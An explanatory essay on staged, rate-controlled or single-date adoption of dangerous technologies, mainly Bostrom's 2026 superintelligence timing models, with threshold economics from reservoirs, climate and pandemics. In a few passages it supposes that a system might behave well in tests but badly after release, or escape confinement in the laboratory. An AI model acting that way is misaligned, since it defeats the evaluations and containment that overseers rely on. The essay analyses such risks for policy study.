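# Staged and rate-controlled transitions to a dangerous technology, compared with a single crossing date

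## From a crossing date to a path

In a staged transition, a society adopts a technology in parts, with time between them to observe the effects. A rate-controlled transition limits how fast the technology may grow more powerful or spread to more people. Both are alternatives to a single crossing, in which a society waits until a chosen date and then adopts the whole technology at once. The choice matters most when a technology could bring great benefits but could also cause an irreversible disaster. Much of the writing on this choice concerns artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking. Engineers who want to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight face a similar choice, as do doctors testing a toxic new drug.

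The usual formal model has one crossing, and its date is the only unknown. The solution takes half a page and makes most of what follows easier to understand.

### State risk and step risk

The model rests on the distinction between state risks and step risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a given condition. A soldier who keeps his head above a parapet faces a state risk, since every minute gives the sniper another chance. A step risk comes from making a transition, however long that takes, and ends when the transition does. Someone crossing a minefield faces a step risk, and running twice as fast does not halve it. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), calling step risk "transition risk".

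State risk is a reason to hurry if, as Bostrom adds, people have a realistic prospect of reaching a condition in which the remaining risks are much smaller. Step risk is not, and it can be a reason to wait if people use the time to prepare. Bostrom thought people would use the time this way before superintelligence. Researchers had only recently begun to work on how to control such a system, and a few more decades might also bring less war and better coordination between states. He judged the world's state risk at the time to be low, so a decade's delay would add little risk and could allow a good deal of preparation.

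The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* goes further and infers that most existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is step risk, because most of it comes from human activity rather than nature. This inference is weak, because the danger of nuclear war also comes from human activity, yet it grows with each year that rival states keep their arsenals, and Bostrom counts it as a state risk.

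He also attached a condition to his main example. He wrote that superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff is fast, meaning that AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. He compared a takeoff of twenty milliseconds with one of twenty hours. The difference hardly matters, because neither leaves people much time to act. During a transition of twenty years, people can act, and what they do may change how dangerous the rest of the transition is.

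### The best single date

Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly probability of disaster while the transition is incomplete. Let *r(t)* be the probability that a crossing at time *t* itself causes disaster. A society that plans to cross at *t* has to last until then, and then it has to survive the crossing. Its chance of doing both is

S(t) = exp(−ht) · (1 − r(t))

where exp(−ht) is the chance of reaching time *t* under a constant hazard. To find the best date, take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, −ht + ln(1 − r(t)), and set its slope to zero. The result is

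−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = h

Here *r′(t)* is the rate at which the crossing risk changes, which is negative while preparation is working. The left side is the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe crossing. While that gain is larger than the background hazard *h*, another year of waiting adds more safety than it removes. Once the gain has fallen to *h*, the society should cross. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits this minimalist model to Binder, who presented it in 2021, and gives the same solution.

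To get numbers out of the rule one needs a shape for *r(t)*. Suppose that the crossing risk starts at *r₀* and shrinks at a steady proportional rate *a*, so that r(t) = r₀ · exp(−at). The condition then gives the risk that a planner should still accept on the day of crossing:

r* = h / (a + h)

The acceptable level of risk, *r\**, does not depend on the starting risk, which affects only the length of the wait. If the starting risk is already below *r\**, there is no reason to wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a rate of improvement of 10 percent a year, the rule gives the following results.

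| Background hazard per year | Risk accepted at crossing | Wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 2 years | 80% |
| 2.5% or more | 20% | none | 80% |

The best crossing date depends almost entirely on *h*, the danger of going without the technology. People who agree about how dangerous a technology is may still disagree about when to adopt it, only because they disagree about *h*. *h* should include only dangers that a successful crossing would end. A hazard that continues at the same level afterwards lowers the chance of survival equally for every date, so it doesn't affect which date is best.

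A government that expects to lose a war within the decade has, from its own point of view, a much larger *h* than humanity as a whole. If it applied the same formula, it would cross earlier, at a risk that everyone else shares.

The condition identifies a peak, but there may be more than one. If preparation stalls for some years and then a discovery makes it fast again, a date that looked best during the stall can be worse than a much later one. This cannot happen with the steady improvement assumed in the table, because the left side of the condition only falls.

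### The level of the technology at each time

In the model, the technology is entirely absent before *t* and fully present after it. Bostrom's own 2026 model adds a pause just before a single launch, but he acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through a gradual process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy rather than at a single moment. He expects the structure of the argument to survive the simplification. Some of it does, but the single-date model assumes that safety comes from the passage of time. The risk *r(t)* falls with the date regardless of what anyone has built or tried, since nobody has built or tried any of the technology before the crossing. A gradual process puts that assumption in doubt.

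We can describe a transition by a path instead of a single date. The path *x(t)* gives the level of the technology at each time *t*, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. A crossing date corresponds to a path that stays at 0 until that date, then jumps to 1 and stays there. Other paths rise in steps, like a staircase, or steadily, like a ramp.

For a staircase of *n* steps the chance of coming through is

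S = exp(−hT) · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where *T* is the time of the last step and each *p* is a per-step risk, the probability that the step causes disaster given that the earlier ones did not. The formula keeps *h* constant for simplicity. In practice a half-adopted technology may well change the background hazard, in either direction.

A planner choosing a path first has to decide how large the steps should be, and they need not be equal. If the planner has some idea of where the danger begins, it may make sense to take large steps while the technology is weak and small ones later. The planner also has to decide how to set the length of the holds, which are planned waits between steps for observation and repair. The planner can fix the length in advance or let it depend on what is found, so that a hold ends when a fault has a remedy.

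A hold that lengthens the transition also lengthens the society's exposure to the background hazard. Four one-year holds added to the transition would lower the chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and by nearly 4 points if it is 1 percent. But a staged transition does not have to end later than a single crossing. In the first row of the table above, the society waits thirty years without any of the technology. It could instead take a first small step in year five, others in the following decades, and the last in year thirty, with no more exposure to the background hazard than before. Staging a transition is therefore a separate choice from delaying it, though the two tend to be proposed together in policy arguments.

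The single-date rule also applies to every hold. Let *W(τ)* be the chance of surviving everything that comes after a hold of *τ* years. The best hold ends when W′(τ)/W(τ) = h, that is, when the proportional gain from holding a little longer has fallen to the background hazard. Unlike in the single-date case, this gain includes whatever people learn by studying a partial version of the technology while it is running.

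The remaining choice is speed. If the steps and the holds both shrink towards nothing, the staircase becomes a ramp, and the planner sets its slope. Average speed does not fully describe a path, however. A technology that reaches full strength in ten years may have climbed by a tenth each year or in two jumps of a half, and the difference matters to someone worried about jumps. Speed also matters if fast change is itself dangerous, for instance because institutions cannot keep up. The idea of choosing a speed is no longer confined to theory papers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reprints a statement by scientists and executives of leading laboratories who want the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the development of AI that does AI research.

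### Two things that can rise in stages

The "level" of a technology conflates two quantities that AI developers can raise independently: how powerful the system is and how much of the world it affects.

Capability staging means building or enabling a more powerful system only after trying a weaker one. For example, a laboratory might train a model, study it for six months, and only then train one with ten times the computing power. Exposure staging means keeping a system fixed while gradually giving it more users or more freedom to act. A laboratory might offer a finished model to a hundred testers, then to ten thousand customers, then to the public. Or it might let the model draft bank transfers for a year before letting it send them. In medicine, the corresponding difference is between raising the dose and giving the same dose to more patients.

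The two kinds of staging yield different evidence. When exposure rises in stages, the early users are a sample of the later ones. If a system gets through 3,000 independent uses without a serious failure, ordinary statistics gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. This holds only if later uses resemble the earlier ones and the system behaves the same way throughout, which are demanding assumptions for a system that has just gained the power to send money. Still, those 3,000 uses are direct evidence about that system, but not about the next model, which has ten times the computing power. Any inference from one model to its successor requires a theory of how such systems change as they grow.

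People who confuse a gradual rollout with gradual growth in capability can therefore be falsely reassured. A company may release each model carefully, to a few users and then to more, even though every model is far more capable than the last. If a single copy of a sufficiently powerful system could do irreparable harm, the number of customers hardly matters, and the step risk may begin in the laboratory before there are any customers. The opposite mistake is to be reassured by small improvements in capability when each one is released to a billion people overnight. For harms that grow with use, such as fraud, exposure is the measure to watch.

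### Whether one step makes the next one safer

A leap with a 20 percent risk can be split into five steps. If the steps only divide up the existing danger, each carries a risk of about 4.4 percent, and the chance of surviving all five is 0.956 to the fifth power, or 80 percent, the same as for the single leap. The holds between steps then give no more benefit than waiting the same number of years before a single leap. But if what people learn from each step cuts the risk of the next by a third, the five risks fall from 4.4 percent to 0.9 percent, and the total risk is about 11 percent, a little over half that of the single leap.

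The arithmetic cannot show which of these cases is the real one. A walker ten paces into the minefield knows that ten patches of ground held no mine. He has learned nothing about the eleventh if the mines were scattered at random, but a great deal if he has noticed along the way what freshly turned earth looks like.

There are reasons to doubt that he will notice in time. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord pointed out that an existential catastrophe leaves no next time in which to do better, so people cannot learn to handle it by trial and error, as they usually have with their inventions. He suggested that estimating a one percent risk accurately from experience might take at least a thousand trials and ten bad outcomes. No staged transition will have a thousand steps or could withstand ten disasters. Bostrom raised a similar worry in 2014, that controlling a superintelligence requires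 foresight and theory, and that direct experience of an intelligence explosion comes too late to use.

But neither point rules out learning from smaller failures. The case for steps depends on people surviving some failures with the same causes as the one they would not survive, so that a repair made after the small accident also guards against the large one. Whether a given technology has such failures is an empirical question, and those who favour staging and those who distrust it disagree about whether taking a small step lowers the risk of the remaining steps.

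## One crossing, with a pause just before it

If small early steps reveal little about a large last one, a society might do better to save its waiting for the point where it learns the most. Bostrom concludes this in his 2026 paper. Under his proposal, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly until they have a system they could launch, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it at scale.

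The argument is that a month of waiting should improve safety more once the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Before that, they work on weaker precursors without knowing which algorithms and architecture the real system will use. Once it exists, they can run it in confinement, probe it for faults and use its own abilities to speed up the safety work. Bostrom adds a political reason to avoid early pauses. If one seems pointless in hindsight, people may refuse a later one that would have helped.

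### A standpoint that makes waiting expensive

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, though much of his earlier work focuses mainly on future generations. He planned a second analysis, aimed at reducing existential risk, but put it off to future work that he says "might never get done".

This choice makes the background hazard much larger. For a planner who cares about humanity's survival, *h* covers only disasters that would end or ruin humanity, but Bostrom also includes each person's ordinary chance of dying, because he expects superintelligence to cure ageing. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, a hazard of 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch everyone keeps the mortality of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching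 at once gives people more expected years than never launching, unless the launch has a more than 97 percent chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/1,400).

He compares the situation to that of a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation but may find a better surgeon by waiting. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, his simplest timing model gives a wait of eight months. The single-date rule gave thirty years for the same starting risk and rate of progress, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent.

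### The two phases

In the fuller model, Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy the system, and Phase 2 is the pause they choose to take after that. The risk of launching falls throughout, by 5 or 10 percent a year in Phase 1. Phase 2 begins with what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall", and then progress slows as researchers use up the easier fixes. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* a year for *L* years, (1 − g)^L of the initial risk remains, which gives the last column below.

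| Subphase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk left at the end, as a share of risk at the start of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 40% (31%) |
| 2d | no end | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the pattern and did not estimate them from data. He also discounts future years at 3 percent, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now, and assumes a mild aversion to risk. The next table lists some of the pauses he finds best, counted from the start of Phase 2. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, before any progress in Phase 1.

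| Time until the system is deployable | Yearly fall in risk until then | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | – | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same three values keep appearing, and they are the times when subphases 2a, 2b and 2c end. The assumed rate of progress drops at each of these times, so waiting may be worthwhile one day but not the next. The exact pause lengths therefore mostly reflect where Bostrom put the drops. His more general result, which doesn't depend on those lengths, is that a planner should pause while progress is fast and launch once it has slowed, unless the remaining risk is still very high.

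Competition also limits how long the pause can last. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. That might cover subphase 2a, but the most common pause in his full table is 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would need the rivals' agreement or a government's order. He suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He is warier of open-ended bans, which could become permanent or end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

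### Why it can pay to hurry through Phase 1

So far the date at which the system becomes deployable has been fixed. Bostrom also lets the planner shorten Phase 1, and in many scenarios the best launch then comes years earlier. Suppose the system is ten years away, the starting risk is 20 percent, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system is deployable. The best launch comes after 10.3 years if Phase 1 is fixed, but after only 1.3 years if the planner can shorten it, because the planner then skips Phase 1 and only pauses before launching.

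Bostrom's parameters imply a launch risk of about 8.3 percent on the slow plan and 10.5 percent on the fast one, so hurrying adds roughly two percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. It also saves nine years of waiting, during which ordinary mortality of 2.5 percent a year would kill about a fifth of the people now alive. For someone who counts only those people, the fast plan is an easy choice. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could easily choose the slow plan, because a failed launch, unlike ordinary mortality, would end humanity.

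The case for launching quickly is weaker when the risk is very high. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 95 percent, the best launch date is in year ten. Even then, the planner shortens Phase 1 and uses the time for Phase 2, where each early month does more good.

Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 by much, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine it. The calculation is also weak in that it assumes the same rates of progress in subphases 2a and 2b whether researchers arrive after ten years of work on weaker systems or after none. If researchers learn how to examine the real system during those years, skipping Phase 1 would shrink the windfall that made skipping it attractive. People who favour a staged approach think experience with weaker systems is very valuable, whereas the model assumes it is worth 5 or 10 percent a year.

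### Objections to the standpoint

The most direct attack on the paper is aimed at its restriction to existing people, which Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls "a kind of deniability clause". If someone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom gave roughly that answer to critics on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper. He said he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible ethics and so deserves study. Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician who has written about existential risk for years, thinks a researcher is responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's results literally.

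A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's simplest timing model, the one without phases, for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the launch moves from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. This fairly small concession delays the launch by a decade because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak. The effect would be smaller in the model with phases, where later years of waiting add less safety. Still, the paper's pause of "months" assumes that people have no such concern for future generations.

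Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he would not require everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban. When a LessWrong reader objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own preferences, Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision and that an analysis can still inform it. A single launch at least gives people something definite to consent to. In a gradual transition, each release may look like a small addition to the last, and the public might never get to decide on the transition as a whole.

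### Tests in place of a date

In Bostrom's last model, unlike those above, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. When the system becomes deployable, its true risk is one of seven values (1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent), which the planner considers equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by 20 percent since the last one. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and the planner uses the result to update the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule.

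For a system that is deployable today, the seven risk values average 50 percent. About ten weeks of safety work cuts the true risk by a fifth, whatever its initial level, so the planner's estimate is 40 percent when the first test is due. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The planner then compares the value of launching now with the value of continuing to work and test.

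The solution is a policy that specifies whether to launch or wait at every moment and for every state of the evidence, so the launch date cannot be set in advance. If the system is deployable today and the risk falls by 5 percent a year in subphase 2c, the expected wait is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years when it is 99 percent, although the planner never learns which it was.

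Testing can lower or raise the average risk at launch. In that scenario, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in 2c is 10 percent a year instead, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The planner is better off in both cases by Bostrom's measure, because it no longer has to delay systems that keep passing for as long as the bad ones. Across his eight scenarios, the gain in expected utility ranges from 0.06 to 3.6 percent. He attributes the small gain to his assumption that tests are rare and that they are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The gain also depends on decision-makers being willing to act on a failed test.

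In another respect, the assumptions about testing are optimistic. Each test has the same chance of going wrong as the launch but harms no one. A system that behaved well in tests but badly after release would pass regardless of its true risk, and the planner would become more confident without good reason.

### What the footnote requires

All of these models have one launch, but Bostrom expects their structure to carry over to a gradual arrival (footnote 7 of the paper). Whether it carries over depends on two conditions.

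Most of the danger may lie in the last step. If the risk of every earlier step is close to zero, the staircase formula reduces to the one for a single crossing. The early steps then matter only for what people learn from them and for any effect they have on the background hazard. The danger could well be concentrated this way for superintelligence, since weaker systems may be unable to overpower humanity.

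A single pause before the last step does little to reduce a risk that is spread over several steps. Bostrom's sixteen-month pause cuts the risk that comes after it by almost half. If a 20 percent risk lies entirely in the launch, such a pause lowers it to 10.5 percent. If the risk is spread equally over five steps and the pause comes before the fifth, the total falls only to about 18 percent, because society has already taken the first four risks.

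Bostrom treats danger before the launch as background hazard. He thinks that systems just short of general intelligence could spread bioweapons or set off a major war, while any medical benefits would take years to pass through trials and reach most people. A rising death rate shortens the best pause. With a system deployable today and a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if mortality doubles at the start of Phase 2.

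The other condition is that researchers can study the system without releasing its dangers. One LessWrong reader mocked Bostrom's plan as building superintelligence quickly in order to "keep it in a box until it's safe", and the equations do assume perfect containment. Subphase 2a includes "slowly ramping capabilities" while researchers look for faults, so the pause itself contains a staged increase, but the model has no term for an accident during that increase.

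Such a term would shorten the best pause. For a person alive today, a 2.5 percent yearly chance that the confined system escapes and kills everyone is as bad as a doubling of ordinary mortality, so it would shorten the pause by the same amount, from 1.3 years to 6.6 months in the example. The term would also weaken the case for hurrying through Phase 1, since hurrying means fewer years without the system and more years with it in the laboratory.

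Under this plan, capability rises fast while exposure stays close to zero until the end. The pause is well timed for a system that becomes dangerous only when widely used, but too late for one that is already dangerous in the laboratory.

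## Why dividing a leap into steps may gain nothing

In the simplest models of a danger with an unknown threshold, many small steps are exactly as dangerous as one leap. Environmental economists have long studied such dangers. A lake, a fishery or an ice sheet may collapse once pollution, fishing or warming passes some unknown level. A technology that can become dangerous well before its final launch poses a problem with the same structure, so the obvious remedy of approaching it in small steps may not reduce the risk.

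### The total risk stays the same

Suppose that disaster strikes as soon as the technology passes a fixed threshold level. Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold lies below level x. A society that climbs from 0 to x causes disaster if the threshold lies between them, wherever it pauses along the way. The total risk is therefore F(x), however many steps the climb takes.

The per-step risks give the same answer. For a step from a level *s* that has turned out to be safe to a higher level *s + d*, the risk is

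p = (F(s + d) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

and the chance of surviving the step is (1 − F(s + d)) / (1 − F(s)). When we multiply these chances over a whole staircase, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 1 − F(x).

If the earlier leap with a 20 percent risk is divided into four steps of equal risk instead of five, each step carries a 5.43 percent risk. After three successful steps, the society still faces a 5.43 percent risk, because the fourth step is as dangerous as the first. That is less than the original 20 percent, which may feel like a reward for going carefully, but a society that had survived the single leap would have no risk ahead of it.

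If the steps are equal in length, each can be more dangerous than the last. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and the society wants to reach 20. Four steps of five points carry risks of 5.0, 5.3, 5.6 and 5.9 percent. The risk rises because each safe step leaves less of the scale where the threshold could lie, which makes it more likely to lie in the next five points. The total risk is 20 percent, the same as for a single leap.

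This reasoning assumes a fixed threshold. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, contrast it with a threshold that varies at random with outside conditions. A level that did no harm last year may then cause a collapse this year, so no level can be shown to be safe. Each level has its own state risk, and the total risk depends on how long the society spends at each.

### Once or never

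Splitting a leap might do no harm even if it doesn't reduce the risk. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, works out whether a planner should ever split one. His example is a freshwater reservoir that rain or snowmelt refills every year. If people draw it down too far, saltwater gets in and ruins it for good. They know their present use is safe, because it has never done harm, but not how much more they could take.

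Diekert calls this kind of learning "affirmative". If people draw more water and nothing happens, they learn that the new level is safe, but not how close they came to the threshold. He compares it to blowing up a balloon. Someone who has blown up many balloons has a good idea of which sizes are safe, but can't tell when this one will burst. Waiting doesn't help either, because in his model people have already learned all they can from similar reservoirs.

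Under these assumptions, a town that has the reservoir to itself should raise its use once or never. If the town keeps its use unchanged for a year, it faces the same decision the next year. Any increase worth making then is worth making now, since the town would get the extra water a year sooner. So a town that decides not to raise its use will never raise it later. If the town wants to reach a higher level, one step carries the same risk as several and takes less time.

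Diekert gives a formula for a simple case, in which the benefit of water grows with the square root of the amount used and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to the full yearly supply. If the town now uses 20 percent of the supply and values a benefit next year at 95 percent of the same benefit this year, the best plan under the formula is to go straight to 34.7 percent and stay there. Each value in the table is the sum of all future benefits, discounted at this rate.

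| Plan | Chance that the reservoir survives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 20% | 100% | 8.94 |
| One step to 34.7% | 81.6% | 9.72 |
| Two equal steps to 34.7%, a year apart | 81.6% | 9.71 |

Splitting the step costs the town about 0.15 percent of the plan's value. All it loses is some extra water in the first year.

The more water the town already knows it can use safely, the smaller the step it should take, because it gains less from an increase and loses more if the reservoir fails. It would go up by only 4.6 points from 30 percent, and it would stay where it is from 34.5 percent or more.

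Most of Diekert's paper is about reservoirs that several users share. Each user keeps all the benefit from the extra water it takes this year, but everyone shares the risk. With ten users in the same example, even the cautious equilibrium (a set of choices where no user gains by changing only their own) takes total use from 20 to 47 percent in one step, at a risk of 34 percent instead of 18. There is always a worse equilibrium too, in which everyone drains the reservoir because they expect everyone else to. Competition therefore makes the single step larger and doesn't lead anyone to split it.

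Diekert notes that similar results had appeared before, and his oldest example is a 1965 book on gambling by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. They studied when gamblers should expose themselves to chance in as few rounds as possible. For example, a gambler has 50 dollars, needs 100, and can only make even-money bets at American roulette, which win 18 times in 38. Staking all 50 dollars at once succeeds 47 percent of the time. Betting one dollar at a time succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time, because it takes many more spins and the house has an edge on each one.

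The comparison with roulette overstates the danger of small steps, because each spin adds a new danger, whereas steps towards a hidden threshold only divide up a danger that was there from the start. Steps become more like spins if each one adds a risk of its own, such as a blunder during the changeover. If each step adds a 1 percent chance of a fatal blunder, the total risk in the four-step example is 23.2 percent, against 20.8 percent for the single leap.

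### Speed limits and overshoot

Diekert finds that a planner who faces a limit on the size of each step takes the largest steps allowed until the target is within reach. For gamblers, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (1972), betting as much as possible isn't necessarily the best strategy if the house caps bets at, say, 30 percent of the target. If the town in the example can raise its use by at most five points a year, it goes from 20 to 25 to 30 percent and then stops at 34.6, slightly lower than it would without the limit, because its target falls as its use rises. The limit alone reduces the total risk only slightly, from 18.4 to 18.2 percent.

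A better reason for small steps is that how far a town goes past the threshold may matter. If the threshold is at 23 percent, a town that jumps to 34.7 overshoots by almost 12 points, while a town that climbs five points a year overshoots by two. Both towns ruin the reservoir, and both were equally likely to, but if the damage grows with the overshoot, the slower town suffers less.

The economist Rafael Rob found a similar pattern in 1991 for firms that build capacity without knowing how large their market is. The industry expands gradually because building far too much is very costly, while building too little several times is cheap. Diekert also changes his model so that some water remains after a collapse but the reservoir no longer refills. A single owner may then do best to approach the final level in several steps, so that more water is left if a collapse occurs. This is true only if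 the value of the remaining water falls steeply enough as the level at which the collapse occurs rises.

Climate change may be a case of this kind. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who, unlike Diekert's, learns over several periods, watching each year how the climate responds to find out where a threshold lies. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), distinguishes the harm extra emissions do by raising the chance of crossing the threshold from the harm they may do by leaving the world worse off after a crossing. Possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent in the main simulations and lower peak warming by up to half a degree. Besides overshoot, the path is gradual because an economy can't replace its capital overnight, which, as Diekert points out,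 limits the size of each step.

Dividing the transition into smaller steps does not limit the harm if crossing the threshold means extinction, because a small overshoot is then as bad as a large one.

### Disasters that take time to appear

In Diekert's main model, a town that has crossed the threshold finds out at once. Many disasters take longer to become apparent. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which it will melt, without anyone being able to tell. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, therefore distinguish between triggering a catastrophe and its occurrence. They compare the trigger to a crack under a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back towards the shore before the ice breaks. But in their model, the planner never notices when the catastrophe has been triggered.

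The "legacy" of the past is the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. The legacy falls during a hold as time passes without a catastrophe, because one that had already been triggered would probably have occurred by then. Diekert's main model rules out this kind of learning by waiting.

How fast the legacy falls depends on the delay. Liski and Salanié assume an exponential delay, meaning that a catastrophe, once triggered, has the same chance of breaking out in every year that follows. If a single step had a probability *p* of triggering a catastrophe and the average delay is 1/λ years, the legacy after a hold of τ years is

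π(τ) = p · exp(−λτ) / (1 − p + p · exp(−λτ))

The numerator is the probability that the step triggered a catastrophe that hasn't yet arrived, and the denominator is the probability that none has arrived, whether or not the step triggered one. For one of the four steps, with a risk of 5.43 percent and an average delay of two years, the legacy falls to 3.4 percent after one year without a catastrophe, 2.1 percent after two, and 0.5 percent after five. With an average delay of twenty years, the legacy would take fifty years to fall to 0.5 percent.

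The exponential assumption favors short holds, because under it the planner starts to learn on the first day. If a catastrophe took at least three years to develop, the planner would learn nothing in the first three years of a hold.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to the full series of steps, again with an average delay of two years. It shows the situation just after the last step, for a society that keeps going unless a catastrophe strikes. If the society moves slowly, the 20 percent includes catastrophes that earlier steps triggered and that struck before it could take the last one.

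| Path to the top | Catastrophe has already struck or is on its way | Legacy if nothing has struck |
|---|---|---|
| One leap | 20% | 20% |
| Four steps, a month apart | 20% | 19% |
| Four steps, a year apart | 20% | 12% |
| Four steps, ten years apart | 20% | 5.5% |

The holds between steps don't change the total chance of catastrophe, only how much of it falls before the last step. With ten years between steps, there is a 15.4 percent chance that the catastrophe has happened by the time of the last step and a 4.6 percent chance that it is still to come. With a month between steps, the figures are 1.2 and 18.8 percent, which also add up to 20 percent. A society that moves slowly is less likely to reach the last step with a catastrophe still to come, but only because it is more likely to have suffered one already.

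Because harm can be delayed, a clean record means little soon after a fast increase, just as a patient who feels well an hour after taking a new drug may still develop side effects later. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two paths to the same level. On one, people raised the level early and then held it almost constant. If they had crossed the threshold, it would probably have been long ago, so their survival is good evidence that they have not crossed it. On the other path, they raised the level sharply only recently, so their survival is hardly evidence at all.

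Surviving a step doesn't necessarily make people bolder. Guillouet and Martimort find that a planner who has survived, and so thinks the threshold is probably still ahead, has more reason to avoid crossing it. Climate models differ on how survival affects caution. In a model by the economists Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski, as described by Li and colleagues, each year without a shift makes the planner more optimistic, so the best carbon tax grows more slowly than the economy. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, where each new temperature proves safe at once and the next rise becomes riskier, the tax grows faster than the economy.

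### Whether to press on or turn back

When a planner may already have triggered a catastrophe, raising the level further may trigger one that earlier steps did not, or worsen one that is already on its way. Liski and Salanié assume that the planner can't prevent or delay a catastrophe once triggered, but can reduce the damage by lowering the level before it arrives.

In the model, each danger has a stock level *Q*, the amount of whatever accumulates, such as carbon dioxide in the air. Let *m*(*Q*) be the net gain from going slightly above *Q* if there were no catastrophes, *D*(*Q*) the damage if a catastrophe strikes at *Q*, and *D*′(*Q*) how fast that damage grows with *Q*. Let *z*(*Q*) be the chance, per unit of further increase, of hitting the threshold just above *Q*.

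The level QE is where a planner should stop if it knows that nothing has been triggered so far:

m(QE) = k · z(QE) · D(QE)

The level QD is the one to aim for if a catastrophe is certainly on its way:

m(QD) = k · D′(QD)

The factor *k* is λ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the yearly discount rate, and it reduces the weight given to the damage because the damage comes later. At a discount rate of 5 percent, *k* is 0.91 for an average delay of two years and 0.29 for fifty. A long delay therefore encourages people to take more risk, even before the legacy is considered.

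If turning back does little to limit the damage, QD is the higher of the two levels. Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers this case, for a planner that starts below both. The level rises and then stops for good somewhere between QE and QD, at the point where

m(Q) = k · [(1 − π) · z(Q) · D(Q) + π · D′(Q)]

The right side is an average of the two dangers, weighted by the legacy π. A higher legacy at the stopping point goes with a higher final level, because a planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably coming anyway has less reason to give up the benefits before it arrives.

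If turning back greatly limits the damage, QD is below QE and the second theorem applies. A planner that starts below QE and follows a path covered by the theorem ends up at QE, and one that has already gone higher ends up back at the highest level it has reached. The legacy doesn't change these final levels, but it can change the path to them. When the legacy is high enough, the planner first lowers the level to limit the damage. If nothing happens, the legacy falls and the planner raises the level again. A planner can therefore take a new step after a hold, which never happens in Diekert's model. Diekert argues that his result still holds with a delay, but in his model a collapse destroys everything whatever the level of use, so turning back gains nothing.

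Liski and Salanié illustrate both theorems with a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to break down. In one simulation, the government gives great weight to the economy. Infections start at 32, and the government lets them rise to a final number between QE (50 infections) and QD (110). A higher initial legacy leads to a higher final number. In the other simulation, the government cares more about deaths. Infections start at 230, and the government imposes a complete lockdown if there is any chance that a breakdown is already on its way. A higher legacy means a longer lockdown, but infections eventually return to 230.

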